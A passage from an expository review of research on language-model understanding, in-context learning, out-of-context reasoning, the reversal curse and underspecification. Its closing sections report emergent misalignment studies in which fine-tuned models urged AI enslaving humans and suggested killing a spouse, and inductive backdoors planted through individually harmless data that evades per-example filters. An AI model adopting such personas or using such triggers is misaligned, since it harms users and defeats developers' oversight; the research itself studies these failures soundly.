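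But perhaps the state represented "contains words associated with France" rather than the country, in which case it was right about the Texan passage. It was mistaken only if we assume that its function is to track the country. Similarly, in an example from *Use and usability*, a state that responds both to faces and to things that look like faces is wrong about the second group only if we assume that its function is to detect faces. The theory of acquired functions is supposed to settle which function a state has. But training may not settle it for our state, since nearly every passage full of words associated with France is also about France.

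Some researchers therefore drop misrepresentation from the test for representation. *Representation in large language models* argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so the test need not include the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that criterion redundant for identifying beliefs. Dropping it makes representations easier to identify, but gives up the feature that most clearly separates them from things that merely carry information, such as tree rings. Experiments can show that a state carries information and that the model uses it, but judging whether the state is wrong also requires a theory of what it is for.

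### Fractured understanding

A model could have states that are about the world and still understand very little. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defines understanding in a way that doesn't depend on language or consciousness. A system understands some property of a target, such as the shape of a planet's orbit, if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
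- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the target.
- The system can derive approximately correct predictions about the property from the model.

Freeborn explains memorisation in terms of description length. A hypothesis H captures a pattern in data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L is a length in bits, and L(D | H) is what remains to be written down once we know the hypothesis. For the 113-hour clock, L(D) is about 87,000 bits, while the rule might take a few hundred and leave nothing to list. Shortcuts can also compress the data, so Freeborn adds that predictions should stay correct when irrelevant features, such as the background of a photograph, change.

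On this account, understanding comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe, who could predict Mars's position only by extending his tables of observations, understood less about its orbit than Kepler did, and Kepler understood less than Newton.

Freeborn counts the grokked modular addition network and Othello-GPT as understanding something about their targets. He also trained two systems on Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned a curve from dates to positions in the sky, which captured real regularities, such as the planet's periodic backward motion, but nothing about the shape of the orbit. The other could fit only elliptical orbits. It estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096 and the planet's year at 687.05 days, close to the modern values of about 0.093 and 687. Freeborn acknowledges that restricting the system to ellipses gave it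 part of Kepler's insight in advance.

Freeborn describes a traditional scientific ideal in which an explanation derives a phenomenon from something more fundamental, puts it in explicit symbols that others can check, and covers many cases with a few principles. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" is that deep learning systems usually fall short on all three counts. He thinks they learn real regularities, but in coordinates that don't match the natural variables of the subject, and as a patchwork of pieces that give one another little support. A modular addition network that has only memorised its training pairs is an extreme case, since getting 5 + 9 right is no reason to expect it to get 6 + 9 right. After grokking, the same mechanism produces both answers. Freeborn thinks patchworks are common partly because a flexible network can fit its data in many ways, and the patchwork ways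 are often easier to find.

This helps explain how a system can be very good at some problems and bad at others that seem easier. It won't persuade someone who doubts that networks represent anything, because Freeborn assumes that physical states can be about things and doesn't try to explain how. The most obvious objection is to the bridge principles. In modular addition, they include the engineers' convention that a certain token stands for 7, which Harnad could call an interpretation supplied from outside. Freeborn counts such conventions as part of the system if they are fixed in advance and applied automatically. On this view, the system that understands consists of the network, encoding and decoding together, so the same weights might understand nothing with a different encoding or decoding.

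Freeborn leaves language models for a separate discussion. He thinks we should first ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world.

### Defining a concept and using it

We usually test whether people understand a concept by asking a few questions about it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test will catch the mistake. The paper uses "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that a person would answer correctly only if they understood the concept. A model that misunderstands the concept in ways no person does can pass the keystone and still fail elsewhere, which the paper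 calls Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to classify examples, write new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. Separately, they asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a fresh query whether what it had written fitted the concept.

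| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

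Guessing would give 50 per cent in the classification and self-agreement columns. Mancoridis and colleagues double the rates for those two results so that guessing scores 1. Their headline figure of 0.55 for classification therefore means about 27.5 per cent of the answers were wrong.

A second, automated test used questions from a standard exam-style benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade the answers. It also had to grade answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. Across nine models, the grade differed from the expected one about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because the test doesn't count cases where a model approves its own mistake.

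The gap between defining a concept and using it is real, but it is less certain that it shows a kind of misunderstanding no person could have. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes they think people who understood the concept would not make. Giving people the same tasks would be stronger evidence. Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether a correct definition was too easy a test of understanding by requiring correct classifications as well. Performance on further questions was only modestly better under this stricter test.

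The formal definition of Potemkin understanding is also very strict, since a single wrong case is enough to meet it. People make careless slips too, so few human exams would be valid by that standard. Some of the models' errors may also be unrelated to the concept being tested. A model could understand strict dominance in game theory but produce a game with the wrong number of players, or make an arithmetic mistake while grading.

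Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models hold conflicting notions of the same concept. The table supports this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted their own examples nearly a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did, but it got about half the editing tasks wrong, which looks more like difficulty with the task or a consistent misunderstanding than conflicting notions. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

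Freeborn's picture of separate pieces fits the results reasonably well. Textbooks contain many definitions of slant rhyme, and a model can learn to repeat them without connecting them to whatever it uses to choose words when it writes a poem. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to describe the addition method taught in school separately from learning to add.

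## How does a model infer a rule that nobody has stated to it?

Models pick up rules that nobody has stated to them. They can do this from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters, or from fine-tuning on thousands of documents that each contain only a small piece of evidence.

### Inferring a task from a prompt

Suppose a prompt contains the lines "France: Paris", "Japan: Tokyo" and "Australia: Canberra", followed by "Turkey:". A large language model will usually answer "Ankara", even without an instruction to name capitals. The model infers the task from the examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

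Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treated it as inference over possible rules. The model's prediction is an average of what each rule would predict, weighted by how probable the prompt makes that rule:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | rule, prompt) × p(rule | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the rules.

If the only possible rules are "capital" and "largest city", and they start with even odds, the first two examples leave the odds even because Paris and Tokyo fit both rules. Canberra is the capital of Australia but not its largest city. To allow for mistakes, we can assume that where the rules disagree, each gives its own answer 95 per cent of the time and the other's 5 per cent. Canberra is then 19 times as probable under "capital", so the odds become 19 to 1, which gives "capital" a probability of 95 per cent.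 For Turkey, the probability of "Ankara" is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 without the Australian example.

Next-token prediction could teach a model to infer an unstated rule because most documents stick to one subject or format. Suppose that biographies in an encyclopedia usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts them better if it works out from the opening that it is reading a biography. The same inference helps with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave "Polish" the highest probability as the next word.

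Such a prompt is still an odd document, since no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still work in a simplified setting where one hidden concept governs each document. After n examples, the weight on a wrong concept, relative to the right one, is proportional to e^(nr), where r is the average logarithm of the ratio between an example's probability under the wrong concept and its probability under the right one. In the capitals case, each example like Australia contributes ln(1/19), or about −2.9, so two of them cut the relative weight to 1/361. The proof requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. Longer examples help because even the inputs carry some information about the concept.

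Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial documents of this kind. The models learned in context, and their performance improved with more and longer examples. Larger models did better than smaller ones even when both had the same pre-training loss, which the theory doesn't explain. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that relaxes some of the theory's assumptions.

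The proof assumes that the rule behind the prompt is one of those that generated the training documents. It therefore explains how a model could select a familiar rule, but not how it could learn a new one. It also suggests that a model will have trouble inferring a rule that its training made improbable, such as one that swaps the labels "positive" and "negative".

### Mechanisms for using examples

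The formula describes what a model's predictions should be, and a network could produce them in several ways. The simplest known mechanism is the induction head. An attention head is one of the parallel units that make up a transformer's attention step, and an induction head completes patterns by copying. If a story mentions "Zorvath Quill" and "Zorvath" appears again later, the head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of "Quill", the token that followed it. This works even for names the model didn't see in training. Exact copying can't produce "Ankara", though, because the prompt doesn't contain it.

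To infer an unstated rule, a model needs some representation of the task. A function vector is a pattern of activity that carries one. Researchers look for it by running a model on many prompts that share a task, such as giving opposites, and averaging the output of a few attention heads. They then add this average to the model's activity on a prompt that contains a word but no examples. If the model responds with the word's opposite, the vector was enough to specify the task. This doesn't explain how the model carries out the task.

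Transformers can also learn to fit a line to data in the prompt. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work in which transformers learned to do this after training on an unlimited supply of different lines. Some researchers worked out parameters that would make a transformer perform gradient descent in its activations, adjusting a temporary line as it processes the examples. Raventós and colleagues caution that it would take more experiments to show that trained transformers work this way.

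### From known tasks to new ones

Raventós and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to solve new tasks after training on a limited number of tasks rather than an endless supply. They trained transformers on a fixed set of M tasks, each defined by a list of eight weights, w. A prompt contained up to 16 inputs x, each with a target y equal to w·x plus random noise, and the model had to predict each target from the pairs before it. Each training prompt had new inputs, but its weights were always one of the same M lists.

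There are two ideal ways to make these predictions. A memorising predictor considers only the M known tasks and weights them by how well they fit the prompt, as in the capitals example. A generalising predictor considers every possible list of weights. Its best estimate is the one from ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y the targets, σ² is the size of the noise, and I is the identity matrix.

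Suppose each task has a single weight, and the only weights in training were 1 and 3. A prompt contains the pairs (1, 2.2) and (2, 4.4), which fit a weight of 2.2. With σ² = 0.25, the memorising predictor favours 3 over 1 by about 3,000 to 1, so it answers as if the weight were 3. The generalising predictor estimates 11/5.25, or about 2.1. More such examples would bring that estimate closer to 2.2, but they would also raise the memorising predictor's odds on 3.

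With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the memorising predictor, doing very well on known tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks they moved towards the generalising predictor, and Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. More training data from the same tasks made models below the threshold rely more on those tasks, but it brought models above the threshold closer to ridge regression, and these models solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

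This is surprising because the memorising predictor always has the lower training loss. The models above the threshold were less accurate than that predictor on their training tasks, but they could solve new ones. Perhaps a model can't store so many tasks precisely and remembers only approximate versions of them. To test this, the researchers made the memorising predictor imprecise too, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better, so imprecise memory alone doesn't explain the result.

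The threshold was also low compared with the number of possible tasks. It only about doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and extra capacity raised it in small models. Raventós and colleagues suggest that language models might also solve tasks quite unlike their training text, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web pages.

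### A trade between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of the switch. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of problem, including linear regression. In a simpler one, each prompt is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the model predicts the next ball. The memorising predictor works out which known urn the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor counts the colours drawn so far, which would work for any urn.

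They treat a partly trained model as a weighted mixture of these two predictors. The weights depend on

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data for each. The first term is the evidence from training in favour of memorising. The second is a penalty for the complexity of a long list of tasks. The other three quantities, α, β and γ, are constants to fit.

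Early in training the penalty outweighs the evidence, so the model generalises. The evidence keeps growing and may eventually outweigh the penalty, after which the model memorises. If α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.4 and the penalty is 40, the two terms are equal when 0.4√N = 40, at N = 10,000. If more tasks double the penalty, the switch comes four times later, at N = 40,000. It comes even later if ΔL also shrinks, which happens when there are so many known tasks that the two predictors give similar answers.

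This is the reverse of grokking, where a network memorises first and learns the general rule later. In modular addition, the general rule gets every training answer right, but here knowing the list of training tasks still improves predictions however long training lasts.

After fitting the formula's three constants to part of the data from 11 training runs, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the transformers' outputs at other stages of training and with other numbers of tasks, without looking at the transformers' parameters. For linear regression, the average R², the share of the variation explained, was 0.97 across many variations of the experiment. Wider networks behaved as if the complexity penalty were smaller, and memorised more.

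The two groups disagree about what happens far above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that more training only brought their models closer to ridge regression. In the urn problem, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, which would mean the threshold depends partly on training time. Under their formula, however, the switch to memorising could also take so long that it never happens in practice. The formula covers only settings where two predictors explain nearly everything, and they tested its fit on sequences from the training tasks, so it hasn't yet been shown to work for new tasks. Compressed file size is also only a rough measure of how hard something is for a transformer to implement.

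### A city from its distances

A model can also infer an unstated rule or fact during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses a conclusion that follows from its training data but is stated in neither the training documents nor the prompt. They studied it because a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough scattered hints for a model to infer it.

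In their main experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five places with code names such as "City 50337". Each document gave the distance or compass direction between one of these places and a known city. For example, a document might say that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but no document gave their real names. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the place being described, so the model couldn't just pick the nearest one. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances.

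One distance places a city somewhere on a circle, and three are usually enough to fix a single point. But the model saw each distance in a separate document and had to answer the test questions without writing out any reasoning. When asked to name a coded city, it gave the right one 56 per cent of the time, averaged over ten fine-tuned models. The baseline was how often the model gave each city's name regardless of which code the question used, which can't exceed 20 per cent with five cities. The model also gave 57 per cent probability to the correct local food in a choice of five, where the other four came from neighbouring countries.

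The models' previous knowledge strongly affected their answers. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned models tended to answer Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. This is what one would expect if the models combined the evidence with a strong prior in favour of well-known places. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities for this reason, so the 56 per cent is not a fair estimate for cities in general.

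### Coins and functions

Distances are so precise that a handful are enough to answer the question. In another experiment, each document reported a single flip of one of four coins. Two coins were fair, and two were biased to land on one side either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Telling a 70 per cent bias from an 80 per cent bias with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine many documents.

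When the researchers asked which of the two biases a coin had, every model favoured 80 per cent, but models trained on 80 per cent coins favoured it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coins a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. The models therefore contained information about the coins' bias, even though their direct answers were poor. GPT-3.5 also failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did this well.

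In a third experiment, GPT-3.5 learned 19 arithmetic functions with random names. Each document showed a function's output for one input, or, for some functions, a combination of functions. The researchers then asked the model to define each function in code. It could do this at least some of the time for most of the simple functions, and it managed additions with unusual constants, such as x + 883. The baseline was at most 1 in 19. But it had trouble with functions such as 3x + 2. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why it defined x − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but failed on x + 5, for which it often gave x + 2 or x + 3.

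GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, which suggests that the ability to infer unstated rules may grow with scale. The paper nevertheless concluded in 2024 that the ability was too unreliable to matter for safety, since inferring dangerous facts would be much more complicated. The data were also unusually helpful, because every document concerned the hidden facts and the code names gave the model labels to associate with what it learned.

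The code names may explain part of the success, because a model can use a single representation to answer many different questions, as Claude did with its representation of France. If fine-tuning makes "City 50337" produce activity similar to that for "Paris", the model could use what it knows about Paris to answer questions about the city's country and food. The same change would also lower the loss on every distance from the city. This is a guess, because nobody looked inside the fine-tuned models to check.

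### Models that describe their own habits

Treutlein and colleagues also ran an experiment without code names. They picked two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and trained a model on short lists of inputs and outputs, with each list following one of the two. They then asked the model which functions it could compute in this task. The question was about the model's own behaviour because the training data had no named object to ask about. GPT-3.5 did poorly, but better than the baseline.

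*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) uses the term behavioural self-awareness for this kind of ability. A clear test would be to fine-tune a model to choose risky gambles, using no documents that call the choices risky, and then ask whether it likes to take risks. A correct answer would mean that the training had changed both the model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. The description could also be too broad, if fine-tuning on a narrow habit affected the rest of the model's behaviour.

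Such answers are hard to judge because a model could be describing either its training data or its own behaviour. Models trained on coins that landed heads 80 per cent of the time predicted heads over 90 per cent of the time, so a model that gave the bias as 80 per cent would be describing the data accurately but not its own predictions. When the researchers scored the stated biases against the models' predictions instead of the data, GPT-4's score rose and GPT-3.5's fell, so the results don't show which the models were describing.

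Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data about it did, so the training data alone can't explain the advantage. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed to match. A simple possible explanation is that the model works out the answer it would give and then reports the property in question. This self-knowledge is useful, but a model that can predict what it will do can't necessarily report how it does it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave an incorrect account of how it does addition.

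### The reversal curse

Language models can infer a lot from a list of distances, but they often fail at a much simpler step. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on a fact in only one order often can't reverse it. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" may be unable to say who the first woman in space was, though a person who learned that fact could.

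Researchers invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about them. Some statements put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. There were 30 facts of each kind, each worded in 30 ways. Accuracy depended almost entirely on whether a question put the name and description in the same order as the training statements.

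| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Partial learning might not show in the model's answers, so the researchers also examined the probabilities it gave to names. For facts with the name first, a question containing the description made the correct name no more probable than a random name from the same data. Larger models and more data didn't help, and adding other facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, didn't either.

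Berglund and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in facts from pre-training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Cruise when asked who her son was. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data and its fine-tuning may have discouraged answers about private people. Llama 1 models without such fine-tuning showed the same gap.

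The form of the loss helps explain the failure. Suppose a training sentence gives a name A and then a description B. Its loss contains a term for the probability of B given A, but none for the probability of A given B. In probability theory the two are connected, since

p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B)

But the network calculates its predictions for each context separately, and the loss on this sentence doesn't require them to agree with the formula.

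If this is right, a different training objective should help, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, got about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama got zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the words in reverse order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text won't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare. Famous facts probably appear in both orders somewhere on the web, but obscure ones may not.

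### Why prompts and fine-tuning give different results

The reversal curse largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either as fine-tuning data or as a long prompt. With the data on the earlier study's invented celebrities in its prompt, the model was almost always right about reversals. After fine-tuning on that data, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question.

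To rule out help from pre-training, they also wrote data sets with nonsense words. One contained comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and tested whether the model could infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. Another contained pairs of statements such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. On both sets, models did better with the data in the prompt than after fine-tuning on it, though the advantage for reversals was smaller than with the celebrities. Fine-tuned models did better than chance on the second set, perhaps because they could reach some of the conclusions by associating words that occur together.

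The largest data set described 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with nonsense names. On this data set, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which makes it more likely to call eagles birds. The reversal curse is therefore weaker for facts that belong to a larger body of knowledge than for isolated ones. Putting the data in the prompt still worked better overall, but it barely helped when the data gave only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest from it.

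These results seem to contradict those of Treutlein and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on the cities and coins tasks with up to 200 examples in the prompt. Part of the difference comes from the set-up. Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of documents for fine-tuning, didn't let the model write out its reasoning, and chose their tasks to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues provided much the same information in fine-tuning as in the prompt, and used a model that could handle very long prompts.

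The kind of inference probably matters too. The fact that City 50337 is Paris explains all the distances in the training data, so a parameter change that captures it lowers the loss on every one of those documents. A training sentence also implies that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington, but storing the fact in that form doesn't improve the prediction of the sentence. Gradient descent therefore directly favors learning the first fact but not the second. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can work out the consequence when asked, using attention to find the name from the description, without having stored it in advance.

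Function inversion is a partial exception. Treutlein and colleagues trained models only to find outputs from inputs, but the models could also find inputs from outputs. The researchers suggest that the models had already learned to invert simple functions in pre-training. Once fine-tuning had taught a model that a function adds 14, it could subtract 14 to find the input without having seen an example. There is no such general method for reversing an arbitrary link between a new name and a new description.

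This explanation also fits the remedy that Lampinen and colleagues tested. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. These additions contained no new facts about the world, but fine-tuning on the enlarged data set worked much better than fine-tuning on the original data, and in many cases better than putting the original data in the prompt. Because the conclusions were now in the training text, learning to predict them lowered the training loss.

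All these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so their success rates are weak evidence about the models of October 2026. The better results from GPT-4 suggest that newer models may be better at piecing together scattered evidence. Many current models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which may help with reversals. A model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall the mother of each, since it learned the fact in that order. It would still be unable to recall the son directly from his mother's name, and the method works only if the list includes the right actor. Lampinen and colleagues left reasoning models for future work. Researchers are still comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning, and *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) does so with formal languages, whose rules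 the experimenter can specify exactly. As long as developers train models on next-token prediction, seeing a fact in only one order will not directly train a model to recall it in the other.

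## Which rule does a model learn when several fit the data?

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on distances that fit the rule that City 50337 is Paris. The same distances fit equally well the rule that City 50337 is a different city in the same place, with its own name and food. Training data always fit more than one rule, a problem that philosophers call underdetermination and engineers often call underspecification.

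When several rules fit the training data, the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. A preference for simple functions is only part of that bias. The choice affects the model's answers only on inputs where the rules disagree, so it has no visible effect on inputs that resemble the training data.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In an early demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward. The agent started at the left of each level, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earned its only reward by reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

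The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent trained on 100,000 levels got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, so the trained agent probably collected most of its coins in passing.

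The coin always stood next to a wall, so the wrong rule "go to the wall" fitted the data as well as "go right" did. To tell the two rules apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. Besides the part that chooses actions, their training method has a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same levels.

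In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The agent chose the gem because it was biased towards colour, and it would be odd to call this a mistake, since nothing in training settled whether the target was "the line" or "the yellow thing".

An agent that fails in a new place may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may have no goal at all. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by comparing how well two explanations predict the agent's path: that it is pursuing one of many possible goals, or that it is producing fixed responses with no goal. In a small grid world, they compared an agent that went to where the target used to be with one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They calculated the probability that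 the behaviour was goal-directed as over 99.9 per cent for the first agent and about 7 per cent for the second. The calculation is impractical in large environments.

Designers can address this by training the model on cases where the rules lead to different behaviour. The CoinRun agent went for the coin far more often when the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. The amount of variety needed depends on the task, and the designer has to think of the wrong rule before adding examples that exclude it.

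### From insecure code to harmful advice

It is hard to list all the rules that fit a language model's training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect that surprised specialists when the team first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security weakness and no comment about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks.

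The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones, 20 per cent of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who had had enough of their husband could have him killed. The rate was about 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a later model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for this broad harmful behaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning.

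At least two rules fit the fine-tuning data: "write insecure code" and "harm the person who is asking". The researchers changed features of the data one at a time to find out which ones mattered.

| Fine-tuning data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no reason given | Misaligned answers 20% of the time |
| The same code, but the user asks for it to be insecure, for instance to teach a class | No similar misalignment |
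| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| Replies that comply with harmful requests | Complies with more harmful requests, but no similar misalignment |

The second row is the most informative because its replies contain the same insecure code as those in the first, and only the stated purpose differs. Supplying a weakness on request is helpful, whereas hiding one in someone's program is acting against that person. Betley, Warncke and colleagues therefore suggest that the misalignment comes from the intent the assistant appears to have in the training data.

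They got a similar effect by training on numbers. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, and removed the instruction from the training data. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers, most often when the question was formatted like the training data. Numbers that GPT-4o produced without the instruction, or when told to be helpful, had almost no such effect.

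Format also mattered for the models trained on insecure code. When the researchers asked them to format their answers as Python code, the share of misaligned answers rose in every model, including some that had seemed unaffected before. So these models had learned something between the two rules. They were often harmful outside coding, but more so when the answer looked like code.

The effect doesn't depend on the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Betley, Warncke and colleagues also trained a base model, which had only been pre-trained, on the insecure code. It replied to everything with code, so they placed their questions inside a small web application. The base model gave more misaligned answers than the chatbot version, though some answers are hard to classify because a reply can be both insecure code and a malicious message.

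Stopping the training early wouldn't reliably prevent the effect. In one open model, the insecure-code and secure-code versions differed measurably in their coding before step 40, but the insecure-code version gave measurably more misaligned answers only from about step 40. Its tendencies to write insecure code and to give misaligned answers then kept growing together.

### Old bird names

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that misalignment is only one example of a wider pattern (*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a species of bird and the assistant gave a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were still the 19th century. It gave the number of American states as 38 and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

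A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked about food, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Researchers examined the second model with a sparse autoencoder and found that the training had increased activity in features related to Israel in general, but not in features for Israeli food.

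This can be dangerous even when each example is harmless. The researchers found that a model trained on harmless biographical details about Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him on its own, adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter that checks examples one at a time would be unlikely to remove any of them. In another experiment, they trained a model on the good intentions of the Terminator in the later films. The character is a killer in the first film, which is set in 1984, and when the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the opposite goals. No training example had shown those goals or mentioned that year, so they must have come from the model's earlier knowledge of the films.

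Chance also affects which rule a model learns. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models on codes that each contained the number of a US president, paired with answers in that president's manner. A model could memorise each code separately or learn that the number identifies the president. In some training runs, the model learned the general rule and applied it to presidents left out of training, while in others that differed only in random seed, it never did. In the successful runs, accuracy on the left-out presidents jumped from chance level to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in training loss. The researchers compare this to grokking.

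### Why the broad rule can win

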